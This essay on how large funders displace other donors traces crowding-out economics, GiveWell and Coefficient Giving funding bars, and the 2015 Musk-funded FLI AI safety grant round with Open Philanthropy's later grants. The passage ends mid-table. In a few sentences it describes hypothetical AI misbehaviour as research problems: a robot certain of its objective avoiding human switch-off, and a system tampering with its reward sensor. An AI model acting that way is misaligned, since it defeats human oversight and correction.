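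Splitting also protects small donors less than the table suggests, because an unfilled gap may still be there next year. Suppose the large funder pays half of the remaining gap every year and no new needs arise. A small donor's $1 million makes next year's gap $1 million smaller, so the funder pays $500,000 less that year, $250,000 less the year after, and eventually offsets nearly the whole gift. The charity gets the money sooner but ends up with little more in total. GiveWell acknowledged this kind of link between years in 2014 but thought it very rough, because charities' situations changed so much from year to year. Research groups often do have needs that carry over, such as a post they couldn't afford to fill, so their donors should take the link more seriously.

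### What economists know about displacement

Economists have mostly studied cases in which a government, rather than a foundation, gives the money. The classic result is in Warr's *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (1983). A public good, such as a charity's work, benefits everyone who cares about it, whoever pays. Warr assumed that people care about their own consumption and the total amount of the public good, but not about who provides it.

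With one private good and all prices set at 1, the argument is short. Person i has income yᵢ, gives gᵢ and consumes the rest, xᵢ = yᵢ − gᵢ. For any total G that the charity receives, there is one amount of consumption at which person i wants to give neither more nor less. Call it fᵢ(G). Adding up everyone's budgets gives

Y − G = f₁(G) + f₂(G) + … + fₙ(G)

where Y is everyone's combined income. Individual incomes have dropped out, so G doesn't depend on who has the money.

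For example, suppose two people each want their own consumption to equal the charity's total. With incomes of $50,000 and $40,000, they give $20,000 and $10,000, so the charity gets $30,000 and each consumes $30,000. If someone moves $5,000 from the richer to the poorer, they give $15,000 each, and the charity's total and their own consumption stay the same. If the government instead taxes each of them $5,000 and grants the $10,000 to the charity, each gives $5,000 less and the charity still gets $30,000. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, calls this prediction complete crowding out.

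Warr's proof requires that everyone affected already gives and that nobody loses more income than they give. It also doesn't extend directly to people who choose between two or more public goods, as almost every foundation does. Like Warr's donors, though, a foundation that only wants a gap filled treats other people's dollars as perfect substitutes for its own.

*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports a laboratory experiment in which researchers unexpectedly redistributed income among group members. As Warr predicted, the total provided didn't change, but individuals tended to adjust their contributions by less than the theory implied.

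Outside the laboratory, many people also enjoy giving for its own sake. James Andreoni built this "warm glow" into the theory in 1989 and 1990. Donors who value their own gift as well as the total won't see a tax-funded grant as a perfect substitute, so they cut their giving by less than the amount of the grant. The economist S. Nageeb Ali made a similar point in a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2016), and added that some people give partly to look altruistic. People who give for these reasons may hardly react when a large funder arrives, but foundation staff, who compare funding gaps as part of their job, seem much more likely to react.

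The charity may react too, because managers who dislike asking for money can stop once a grant arrives. In *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?* (2003), Andreoni and Payne followed 233 arts organisations and 534 social service organisations over 14 years. They found that a $1,000 government grant reduced fundraising spending by $265 at the arts organisations and by $54 at the social service organisations.

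Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, then measured how much of the fall in donations came from donors responding to grants and how much from charities fundraising less. They used US tax returns from 1985 to 2002 for 8,062 charities working on subjects such as housing, food and employment. Events such as hurricanes increase both grants and donations, which can hide crowding out, and a simple comparison in their data suggested there was none. To find changes in grants that were unrelated to donors' enthusiasm, they used the seniority of each state's members of Congress, which may affect how much federal money reaches local charities. To find similar changes in fundraising, they used charities' debts and the cost of their premises, on the theory that managers under financial pressure raise more money while donors rarely notice the pressure.

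| Estimated effect of a $1,000 government grant | Change |
|---|---|
| Fundraising spending | −$141 |
| Donations lost because of reduced fundraising | −$798 |
| Donors' direct response to the grant | +$41 |
| Total private donations | −$757 |

The fundraising cut reduces donations so much because each extra dollar of fundraising brought in about $5.64. Including the $141 it saves on fundraising, the charity has about $385 more to spend on its services. Donors who learn of the grant, if any do, don't seem to give less because of it.

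The total is much less certain than the table suggests. Its standard error is 29.5 cents per dollar, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% crowding out to more than 130%. The estimate also depends on which charities are included, rising to 126% when environmental groups are added and falling to 55% when crime and legal charities are left out. *Crowding out Both Sides of the Philanthropy Market* (Andreoni and Payne, 2008), an earlier draft with almost 3,100 charities, put it at 56%. Many older studies found effects near zero. The political measures also predict grants only weakly, although Andreoni and Payne used a statistical method suited to weak predictors and got nearly the same answer with two other methods.

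The 76% figure shouldn't be used in the formula for a gift to an AI safety institute, because it comes from government grants to American social charities. Many of those charities raise money from the public, while a small research group may have five donors and no fundraising department. But a large gift could easily reduce fundraising there too. If a director spends two months a year visiting donors and a foundation then covers the whole budget, the director will probably stop the visits, and the other donors may stop giving without ever deciding to. The funder can ask about this before making the gift. Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments could require charities to match part of a grant with new private donations.

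A grant can also increase other giving. When a project has high fixed costs, donors may hold back because they doubt it will raise enough. Andreoni explains in an NBER article how a large early gift can remove that fear. Such a gift can also persuade others that the charity is good. In these cases, d in the formula is negative, and total funding rises by more than the gift itself. This seems most likely for a new organisation that still needs to fill its budget, and least likely for one that a large funder has already promised to support.

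### The funding bar as a measure of crowdedness

Few donors can predict d for every recipient, but a large funder's bar gives them a rough idea of what a displaced dollar will do. A funder might rank projects by value per dollar and find that the best $200 million are worth at least 8 units per dollar and the next $200 million between 6 and 8. If it has $200 million, it can set its bar at 8. If its budget doubles, the bar falls to 6. But if its researchers also find another $200 million of projects worth at least 8, the bar can stay at 8. The field's total spending doubles in both cases, so a neglectedness score couldn't distinguish them.

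Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that Good Ventures' assets had grown by roughly half since the end of 2023, yet Coefficient lowered its bar for global health and wellbeing only from about 2,100x to about 2,000x. One reason it gave was that it had been finding better opportunities in new areas, such as reducing lead exposure.

The "x" compares a grant with giving money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. At 1,000x, each dollar must do as much good as giving that person $1,000, or save a year of healthy life for every $100. At 2,000x, the year of healthy life may cost only $50. GiveWell uses multiples of a different benchmark, and Coefficient estimates that 9x in GiveWell's units equals about 2,000x in its own. AI safety has no common unit like this, and a reader of GiveWell's 2015 post asked how a comparison with cash transfers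 could work for catastrophic risks. Funders in that field can still ask whether their weakest grant this year was worse than their weakest last year.

### Coefficient Giving's $1 billion

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* that it would raise that year's commitment from $175 million to $1 billion and halve its own bar for global health and wellbeing, from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. It called the increase a one-off surge, made mainly because it expected much more money for this work in the coming years, both from Good Ventures and from others. If so, good projects would be harder to find later, and charities needed to start growing now. It also thought that advanced AI, if the world handled it safely, might make people so much richer that they needed less of this kind of help.

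GiveWell had already lowered its threshold that year from 8x to 6x. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), it sets the threshold so that it expects to be able to fund everything above it, and the change might allow about $90 million in grants that it wouldn't otherwise have made. Its research team had grown from 38 people to 79 in two years. More researchers should find more good projects, which would raise the threshold, but GiveWell's expected funding grew faster than the supply of those projects.

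| | Earlier bar | Bar in July 2026 | July bar in the other organisation's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, global health and wellbeing | about 2,000x | about 1,000x | about 4.5x |
| GiveWell | 8x | 6x | about 1,300x |

By this conversion, GiveWell's weakest grants did about a third more good per dollar than Coefficient's. Coefficient could therefore do more good by moving money to GiveWell until the two bars met, which was its main reason for choosing GiveWell. But the conversion is uncertain. Coefficient revised it by 44% in GiveWell's favour in 2025, after the two organisations assessed samples of each other's grants and their estimates for Coefficient's grants differed by a factor of about three. Without that revision, GiveWell's 6x would have converted to only about 930x, slightly below Coefficient's new bar. For donors, the bars are more reliable as evidence that both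 funders have lowered their standards than as evidence of which funder is better at the margin.

The policy of equalising bars also displaces other people's gifts. If individuals give GiveWell more, its bar falls and Coefficient has a reason to move money to its own global health programmes. Coefficient has already responded to a shortfall. Donors other than Coefficient gave GiveWell $307 million in 2024, against a projected $421 million, and Coefficient listed the gap as a minor reason why GiveWell's weakest grants had come to look about as good as its own. A small donor's gift to GiveWell might therefore, in effect, fund either organisation's grants. This should be a serious concern for donors who support GiveWell because they distrust riskier grants for policy and research. Donors who trust both organisations needn't mind, because the bars should be roughly equal, and Coefficient says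 its announcement shouldn't push donors towards either one.

Advice to other donors differed mainly over whether GiveWell could soon use their money. GiveWell said that the needs far exceeded its resources, and that it would tell donors if it ever had enough funding that it thought they had better options. Coefficient conceded that GiveWell's next dollar would do less good than in the past couple of years, and that some funders might reasonably give elsewhere as a result, but it warned against giving this too much weight. Some donors argued that $1 billion would cover nearly everything GiveWell expected to grant in 2026, so others could spend a year supporting smaller organisations. But GiveWell's plans depend on its income. It had made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. Nobody outside GiveWell could tell whether another $100 million would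 sit in an account or lead to another $100 million of grants.

*GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* (Lewars, 2026) discussed GiveWell's $276 million grant in August for 92 million bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Lewars, who advises wealthy donors and runs a fund that competes for their money, argued that calling a charity "full" makes little sense because nearly any charity can use more money at some level of value. He preferred to speak of a price. The nets were rated at about 16 times GiveWell's benchmark, and even if the charity's next project were rated at only 12 times, it would be worth twice GiveWell's threshold.

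Lewars also credited donors to GiveWell's Top Charities Fund, which paid $57.9 million of the grant, with both buying nets at 16x and freeing GiveWell's more flexible money for other grants at about 6x, but the same dollar can't do both. If GiveWell and Coefficient would have covered the full cost anyway, the donors' money was worth about 6x. It was worth 16x only if some of the nets would otherwise have gone unfunded.

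He advised most people to carry on as before. Donors giving millions might reasonably pause if they disliked having their money held before it was spent, and GiveWell accepted this as a reason. GiveWell raised $415 million in 2024 and directed $397 million, so it probably held most of that year's money only briefly. It could hold money for longer if it raised much more.

Eric Dalva made a broader objection on the Effective Altruism Forum. He considered the $1 billion grant a mistake because he thought gifts for AI, biosecurity and American democracy would do much more good over ten years than gifts for global health. Commenters pointed out that Moskovitz was increasing budgets in every category, and Dalva said he would oppose the grant much less if it wasn't taking money from other causes. His revised view applies the idea of displacement to a whole foundation. On this view, a donor who cares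 about AI safety would judge the grant by what Good Ventures would have funded instead.

All of this advice depends on funding that may never arrive. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (September 2026) describes the expected funding as the product of three very uncertain numbers: the value of some volatile assets, the share their owners will soon give away, and the share of those gifts that will go to global health and wellbeing. Coefficient thought the total was as likely to be much larger than it expected as to be low or zero. It was also offering $200,000 to more than $50 million each to start or expand funds that might later use $100 million or more from other donors. If those donors don't appear, charities will have expanded in expectation of income they won't receive. GiveWell's threshold will then probably have to rise again, and a small gift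 would do more good than it did in July 2026.

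## 2015: Musk's $10 million and the decision to add to it

In January 2015, Elon Musk promised $10 million to AI safety research, nearly six times what the whole field had spent in 2014, by AI Impacts' estimate. Open Philanthropy, then a project inside GiveWell, was choosing its causes and had to judge whether AI safety research still needed its money. It decided to add about $1.2 million.

### The conference and the gift

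The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was a new charity run by volunteers. Its president was Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, and Tallinn was one of its founders. In January 2015, FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and afterward published an open letter calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". The signatories included research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that the field's main charity had no impressive endorsements, and although that was still true of the charity, the cause itself now had some.

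Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX and advised CSER, took part in the conference (CSER, 2015). On 15 January, FLI announced that he would give it $10 million for a worldwide research programme. Musk said in the announcement, reprinted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), that leading researchers considered AI safety important and that he agreed.

Open Philanthropy also changed its view because of the letter, although it didn't know how many signatories were worried about losing control of advanced AI. GiveWell reasoned that if they were worried, the problem deserved more attention. If they had signed without thinking much about it, the people best placed to examine the risk weren't examining it, which was also a reason for concern. Because this argument reaches the same conclusion either way, the letter gives it little support. The letter was better evidence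 about whether respected academics would accept money for this work.

### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered about $6 million in a first round and kept $4 million for later. It published its call for proposals on 22 January and gave researchers until 1 March to send a short application. Under its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), teams could ask for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for a project of up to three years, or $500,000 to $1.5 million for a centre on AI policy. FLI expected about half the money to go to computer science and the rest to policy, law, ethics, economics and education.

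FLI also tried to limit displacement of other funding. It wanted research too long-term, speculative or unfashionable for anyone else to fund. It thought a good candidate for its money would usually be a poor one for the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American academic research, or for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Finalists had to list all their current and pending funding. These rules made it more likely that a grant would pay for something new, though other funders may reject a project because it is weak.

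Business Insider's *We now know how Elon Musk's $10 million donation will help ensure* reported that Tegmark told Bloomberg all earlier investments had gone into making AI more intelligent, and that this was the first in managing it wisely. Tegmark overlooked the donors who had supported MIRI and FHI for years. Open Philanthropy made the narrower claim that these were the first grants openly aimed at mainstream academic work on the subject.

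### "Unclear" in March

In March, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* described Open Philanthropy's search for causes. Open Philanthropy had paused its own investigation of AI when it heard about the conference, and had sent to it Howie Lempel, who worked on global catastrophic risks, and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student who advised it on AI. It now considered the cause highly important, but it wrote that it was unclear how to think about the cause's "crowdedness", and it didn't know what opportunities would remain after Musk's gift.

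Musk's money would add $2 million a year for three years, roughly doubling the field's spending, so under the logarithmic formula, the value of the next dollar would have fallen by nearly half. But Open Philanthropy couldn't tell from this whether any good project would go unfunded. It found this easier to judge for biosecurity, its top priority, because it would have been surprised if other funders soon paid for most of the promising work there. For AI, it decided to stay in close contact with FLI and follow what got funded and what gaps remained.

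### How Open Philanthropy read the proposals

According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Lempel then read the first-round applications for Open Philanthropy, with help from Dario Amodei, an AI researcher and one of its technical advisers. They concluded that with only $6 million, FLI would have to reject a number of promising proposals.

FLI had to decide how many teams to invite to the second round, so it asked Open Philanthropy roughly how much it might give. Open Philanthropy also advised on which teams to invite. Amodei argued for 11 proposals that, in Open Philanthropy's view, would probably have dropped out without his support. FLI invited ten of them, and four won grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017).

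Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI that it planned to give at least $1 million. This helped FLI plan the second round. It was also a gesture of good faith, because Open Philanthropy had been deeply involved in FLI's competition but had not yet paid for any of it. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers also talked to applicants and other researchers, and passed on their complaints. For example, some applicants didn't understand the limit on overheads, the share of a grant that a university may keep for its general costs.

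The review panel, which included Amodei, made the final choices in late June. Open Philanthropy's representatives attended and concentrated on the proposals whose funding depended on how much it gave, because the best would get Musk's money anyway and the panel would reject the weakest however much money it had. Open Philanthropy settled on $1,186,000, enough for FLI to fund every proposal that the panel considered among the strongest.

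On 1 July, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced 37 winning projects and about $7 million in grants. *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later FLI summary, gives the total as $6.5 million, perhaps because some grants turned out smaller than planned.

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists the winners, which included projects on getting AI systems to explain their decisions, keeping weapons under human control, and the economic effects of AI. Open Philanthropy was pleased with this variety because it thought nobody could yet know which research would matter. But the largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge, so about a fifth of the money went to two institutes, FHI and CSER, that had worked on these risks before Musk got involved.

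### How much good work still lacked money?

Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that FLI received about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million, more than 16 times what it had offered. In its August report on the cause, GiveWell mentioned these applications as one sign that researchers could make progress on the problem.

| Stage of the 2015 round | Proposals | Money |
|---|---|---|
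| First applications, due 1 March | about 300 | about $100 million requested |
| Invited to send full proposals | about 75, roughly the strongest quarter | |
| Chosen for grants, 1 July | 37 | about $7 million |
| Chosen, but below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy decided to give | about 8 | $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy |

After Musk's $6 million, about $94 million of requests had no funding. About $1.2 million, a little over 1% of that amount, was enough to fund all the remaining proposals that the panel considered among the strongest. The percentage is very rough, because FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, so many teams probably asked for less in the second round. Even so, a donor who used unmet requests to measure room for more funding would have greatly overestimated it.

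FLI's own estimate of the number of high-quality proposals was also too high. It had polled its reviewers before the second round and shared the estimate with Open Philanthropy. When Open Philanthropy read the proposals, it thought they were strong overall but found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied. GiveWell pointed out that FLI had a reason to disclose weaknesses in the proposals as a partner, but a reason to present them favourably as a charity asking for money. Most intermediaries that ask donors for money have the same conflict, so a donor who wants to know how much good work lacks funding should read at least some of the proposals.

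The field, however, may have been able to use more than $1.2 million well. Applicants had little more than five weeks to write about an unfamiliar subject, and some weren't sure what research was eligible. Several considered withdrawing because the full proposals were long and the likely grants were small. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds, and the winning projects included little on deep learning, the branch of AI that produced most of the later advances. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason, but never had the chance to ask the researchers who withdrew. A competition with larger grants and six months' notice might have revealed a much larger funding gap.

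The cut-off may also have depended on how much money the panel expected. The panel met knowing that at least $1 million more was coming. If it had expected $3 million, it might well have described a few more proposals as among the strongest. Open Philanthropy could check the quality of proposals just below the cut-off, but it couldn't know where the panel would have set the cut-off with a different budget.

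### Musk's cap and the three-year rule

Open Philanthropy thought the extra projects would very probably not have been funded in this round without its grant. The only other money was Musk's $6 million, a limit he had set from the start. He might have raised it when good applications came in, but Open Philanthropy made its grant only after deciding that this was unlikely. However, FLI had known since May that at least $1 million was coming, so it had less reason to ask Musk for more.

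FLI also had the other $4 million of Musk's gift. If FLI would otherwise have spent some of that early, Open Philanthropy's grant left more for AI safety research in later rounds, so displacing that early spending would have done little harm.

A less obvious problem came from Musk's condition that FLI spend his money evenly, $2 million in each of three years. Most applicants wanted the same amount in each year of their project, and some projects lasted only one or two years. Suppose the best proposals cost exactly $6 million and consisted of three-year projects that together cost $1.8 million a year and one-year projects that together cost $600,000.

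| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's money | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Three-year projects | $1.8 million | $1.8 million | $1.8 million | $5.4 million |
| One-year projects | $0.6 million | none | none | $0.6 million |
| Money left over | −$0.4 million | $0.2 million | $0.2 million | none |

FLI would have to reject $400,000 of good one-year projects while another $400,000 sat unused in the later years. A donor without Musk's restriction could pay for the rejected projects. But if the one-year teams agreed to spread their work over three years, they would need $200,000 a year, and FLI could fund every project without another donation.

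Open Philanthropy paid for some projects and asked other teams to stretch theirs out, which many agreed to do. Lempel helped redesign the budgets, and Open Philanthropy later thought that about ten projects would probably have lost some of their value without this help. Part of the apparent shortage of money therefore came from a mismatch between one donor's payment schedule and the applicants' plans, which the field's total spending would not have revealed.

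### Could the projects have found other money?

Open Philanthropy admitted that some of the projects in the round would probably have found money elsewhere. This did not worry it much, because it was far from clear that most of them would have. It also cared about the round as a whole, since talented researchers who applied and got nothing might lose interest in AI safety.

The first reason is sound but incomplete. If half the projects supported by the $1,186,000 would have found other money, about $593,000 would still have paid for research that nobody else would have funded. The value of the other half would depend on what the other funders did with the money they saved. The NSF, for example, would probably have spent it on ordinary computer science.

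Even for a single recipient, it is hard to work out whether another donor would have paid if FLI had not. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that AI Impacts received $49,310 from the round and $8,700 from FHI. FHI's money covered work until September 2015, and FLI's covered the following year. FHI clearly liked the project and was about to receive a share of a much larger grant from the same round, so it might have paid for another year if FLI had said no, but nobody can tell from the two grants.

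The second reason, encouraging the field as a whole, had made displacement seem unimportant in 2015, but it looked weaker later. In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy noted that the round would have gone ahead without it, and concluded that its money had probably made only a relatively small difference to these wider benefits.

Open Philanthropy also became more worried about another kind of displacement, in which some researchers might describe their proposals in terms of AI safety and then carry on with work they had already planned. A grant to them could look fully counterfactual, because no other funder had offered the money, yet barely change the research.

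Later work could also make early research redundant. In its August report, GiveWell considered the risk that, because the largest dangers were probably decades away, others would do the most important work once those dangers were closer and easier to understand. GiveWell replied that powerful systems might arrive sooner than expected, and that a mature research field takes a long time to build. The second point is stronger for a donor in 2015 because it applies even if the early results are soon out of date.

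### Open Philanthropy's review in 2017

About a year and a half after the projects began, Open Philanthropy reviewed the whole round. Daniel Dewey considered four of the 37 projects particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they seemed unlikely to have happened without the round. Six projects on policy and strategy probably wouldn't have interested Open Philanthropy, and at least some of them might have gone ahead anyway. Eight grants went to people or groups in effective altruism who were somewhat likely to have done similar work regardless.

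Open Philanthropy clearly described only nine of the 37 projects as both worth funding and unlikely to have happened otherwise. Some of the other 28 may also qualify, including the four that Dewey liked best. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in these judgements because it hadn't studied the projects in depth, but they make the case for adding to the round look less certain than it did in 2015. If Open Philanthropy would have wanted to fund only a minority of the winners directly, Musk's $6 million might have covered most of those without Open Philanthropy's money.

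About eight projects were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to give. Based on their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy didn't publish the same figures for the 29 projects above the cut-off, so we can't tell whether the marginal projects did worse than the average one. It also couldn't be sure that all eight depended on its money. Without the grant, FLI might have funded some of them by cutting everyone else's budgets, in which case part of the $1,186,000 paid for larger budgets across the round.

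FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the round and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended. Musk deserves most of whatever credit the funders can claim for these, since his money paid for most of the projects. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley and one of the grantees, also persuaded the NSF to include similar language in a call for proposals. Open Philanthropy understood that an NSF official had contacted him partly because of FLI's open letter, which came before Musk's gift.

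Lempel thought the benefits of taking part had been worth the money, but was less confident they had been worth the substantial time he spent. He and Dewey were largely judging their own work. Dewey had helped FLI run the competition while working at FHI, which shared the largest grant, and then joined Open Philanthropy. In 2015, Open Philanthropy disclosed this role and a long list of other connections between its staff and the applicants. In such a small field, it would have been hard to find a well-informed reviewer with no connections.

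### Three funded projects

Open Philanthropy was especially interested in projects on how machines could learn what people value. It mentioned three researchers with successful proposals of this kind. Their later work shows how far anyone can trace a grant's effects.

Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, received $342,727. He had proposed a cooperative version of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person and works out what goal would explain their actions. The standard version assumes that the person acts as well as possible, without taking the machine into account. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the person and a robot as partners in a game. Both succeed when the person gets what they want, but at first only the person knows what that is. The researchers proved that acting as one would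 alone is no longer the best strategy, because teaching the robot can lead to a better result. For example, someone making coffee in front of a new robot might open the right cupboard slowly so that the robot could see where the beans were.

Russell and his colleagues then used the same approach to study off switches. In their model, a robot can either announce its plan, which gives a person the chance to switch it off, or go ahead without asking. A robot that is certain of its objective avoids the person's control, but one that is uncertain has a reason to leave the switch working, because it can treat a decision to switch it off as evidence that the plan was bad.

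*AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016) lists the cooperative learning paper among the project's publications, and the proposal had described the paper's main idea in advance, so the link between the grant and the paper is about as clear as a donor could hope for. Other researchers still used the idea years later. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) discusses it as a formal statement of the problem of matching a robot's goals to a person's. But Russell had raised these concerns with GiveWell in early 2014, before the grant existed, and a scientist of his standing might have found other funding for the work. Open Philanthropy later gave Berkeley about $5.6 million for a research centre led by him.

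Owain Evans, a researcher at FHI, received $227,212 to study how a machine could learn what people want even when they make mistakes. A program that assumed people plan perfectly would conclude that someone who puts off an essay every day doesn't care about finishing it, even if they do. Evans and his colleagues built a program that allowed for false beliefs and inconsistent behavior like this. Kumar (2016) reported in *AI Researcher Owain Evans* that the program inferred preferences accurately in simple simulated worlds, and that its answers were broadly similar to those of hundreds of people in an online survey. The tests covered only simple everyday situations, so they can't show whether the method would work for human values as a whole.

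The timing makes it harder to credit the grant for Evans's first paper. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) gives 1 September 2015 as the start of the grants, and a conference accepted the paper that autumn, so he and his colleagues had probably done much of the work before the money arrived. The grant is more likely to have helped with later work, including an online textbook that they started writing in 2016 to bring programmers and mathematicians into the field. FLI later gave Evans and a colleague another $225,000 for a different project, according to Evans (2020), so it was presumably satisfied with the first one.

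Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, received $50,000. He wanted people to keep control of machines too capable for them to check unaided. He planned to have people examine only a machine's most informative decisions, with less capable AI systems helping them judge the work of more capable ones. A year into the project, *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) listed three courses Christiano had taught at a summer programme but no papers.

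A donor judging the project by its publications at that point would have been disappointed. After finishing his doctorate in 2017, Christiano joined the AI company OpenAI and eventually led its language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021). In *Publications*, Christiano lists several later papers, written with colleagues, on training language models from human feedback. One, from 2021, is about summarising whole books, which resembles the problem in his proposal because people need a long time to check the summaries.

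There is no good evidence that this was an extraordinary return on $50,000. Christiano already had the idea when he applied, and OpenAI later gave him a job and colleagues. Amodei, who had helped judge the 2015 proposals, co-wrote some of the papers. Open Philanthropy thought its part in the round might have increased Amodei's engagement with AI safety, but it wasn't confident about this.

Open Philanthropy also did not name the eight projects near the cut-off, to protect the researchers' reputations. If the panel ranked Russell, Evans and Christiano well above the cut-off, Musk's money would have paid for all three without Open Philanthropy's grant.

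## 2016 to 2021: Open Philanthropy's first large grants

In 2015, Open Philanthropy had added a little money to an FLI grant competition that Musk mostly paid for. From 2016, it chose the recipients itself. By January 2019, it had become the large funder whose plans other donors had to guess. It had committed $30 million to the AI company OpenAI and $55 million to a new think tank, each several times what Musk had given FLI.

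### Karnofsky's case in May 2016

In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that risks from advanced AI would be a major priority for the year. Dewey would work on them full-time, and Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead would give them significant time, although both were generalists and other work would suffer. Karnofsky hoped to recommend at least $10 million in grants in each of criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity, but he set no target for AI. He wanted to start soon in the best causes partly because he expected more philanthropists with a similar approach to appear, after which Open Philanthropy's money would make less difference.

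He set out the full case in May, while Open Philanthropy was still part of GiveWell. His biggest reservation had long been that nobody could do useful work so early. He now thought there was at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He had also learned of technical problems that researchers could start on immediately. For example, a program that plays a video game learns to do whatever raises its score. A much more capable system with access to the outside world might raise its score most easily by tampering with the sensor that reports it, and tests on simple games wouldn't reveal this.

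Karnofsky's staff had surveyed the researchers, funders and institutions whose work touched on risks from AI. AI research as a whole had plenty of academic and corporate money, but only a few organisations focused on the risks, and most of them had ties to effective altruism. Karnofsky thought some of these had substantial room for more funding. By then Musk was giving time and significant funding to OpenAI, which was still a non-profit. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size. Interested government agencies seemed to be heavily constrained, and individual donors gave less or cared about other parts of the problem.

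So spending was low, and no other funder seemed likely to step in. It was less clear whether many good projects lacked money. Karnofsky saw few "shovel-ready" opportunities, meaning grants that his staff could assess quickly. He normally preferred causes with plenty of them, because Open Philanthropy was shorter of staff than of money. He made an exception for this cause and committed senior staff time to it, hoping to find better opportunities later.

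The neglectedness formula doesn't account for grantmakers' time. If a foundation's staff can investigate only ten grants a year, giving it another million dollars may change nothing that year. But a much smaller donor who can find and judge an eleventh project without the staff's help may add a lot. Open Philanthropy admitted in 2025 that it had been slow.

Karnofsky listed reasons to doubt his conclusion. Several well-funded AI laboratories had expressed interest in reducing the risks and might end up doing everything that mattered. His closest advisers and the effective altruism community might also form an "echo chamber" that reinforced his views. His team had asked 35 AI researchers to talk, made a particular effort to reach sceptics, and spoken to 25 people. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but a few prominent researchers they suspected were highly sceptical declined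 to talk. Most of those who did talk had spent little time on the subject, so their general support was weak evidence.

A year later, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) still described the cause as very neglected. Dewey had thought it quite possible that growing interest in AI would draw in many other funders, but few had come. Karnofsky's forecast had held up so far. But some donors may have stayed away because a large foundation had just called the cause a priority, in which case Open Philanthropy's own announcement partly caused the lack of other money.

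### Berkeley and the doctoral students

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy's staff knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on risks from AI. They also believed that successful attempts to build a field very often included new academic centres, because a centre makes it easier for researchers to learn about a subject and build a career in it.

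Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder. He had committed most of this, or soon would, and he didn't plan to announce a centre without substantially more. He thought a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's $1.1 million a year would cover more than half of the first year's budget but only about 16% of the eventual one.

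Russell had also applied to the NSF for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for its decision. If the NSF agreed, the two grants would total about $2 million a year, far less than Russell thought he could use, so there was little risk of funding the same work twice.

Open Philanthropy recorded a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The second condition was easy to meet, since one favourable adviser was enough. In January 2021, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. This more than doubled the annual amount. The renewal is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was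 satisfied, but much weaker evidence that the research reduced any risk.

Open Philanthropy also paid doctoral students directly. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* names seven students in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. They shared about $1,245,000 over five years and could choose their own research. Three worked on subjects close to safety: proving that systems are reliable, getting robots to learn safely, and understanding what happens inside neural networks. The other four worked on subjects such as language and statistical methods. One of these four, Noam Brown, had helped create the first program to beat top players at no-limit poker.

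Students this strong would probably have found money for a doctorate elsewhere. The fellowship therefore made a difference mainly if it changed what they worked on, which a count of fellows doesn't measure. The table adds the next three classes, using Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* and 2021 announcement.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Share accepted | Approximate cost over five years |
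|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | more than 180 | 7 | under 4% | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | more than 175 | 8 | under 5% | $2,325,000 |
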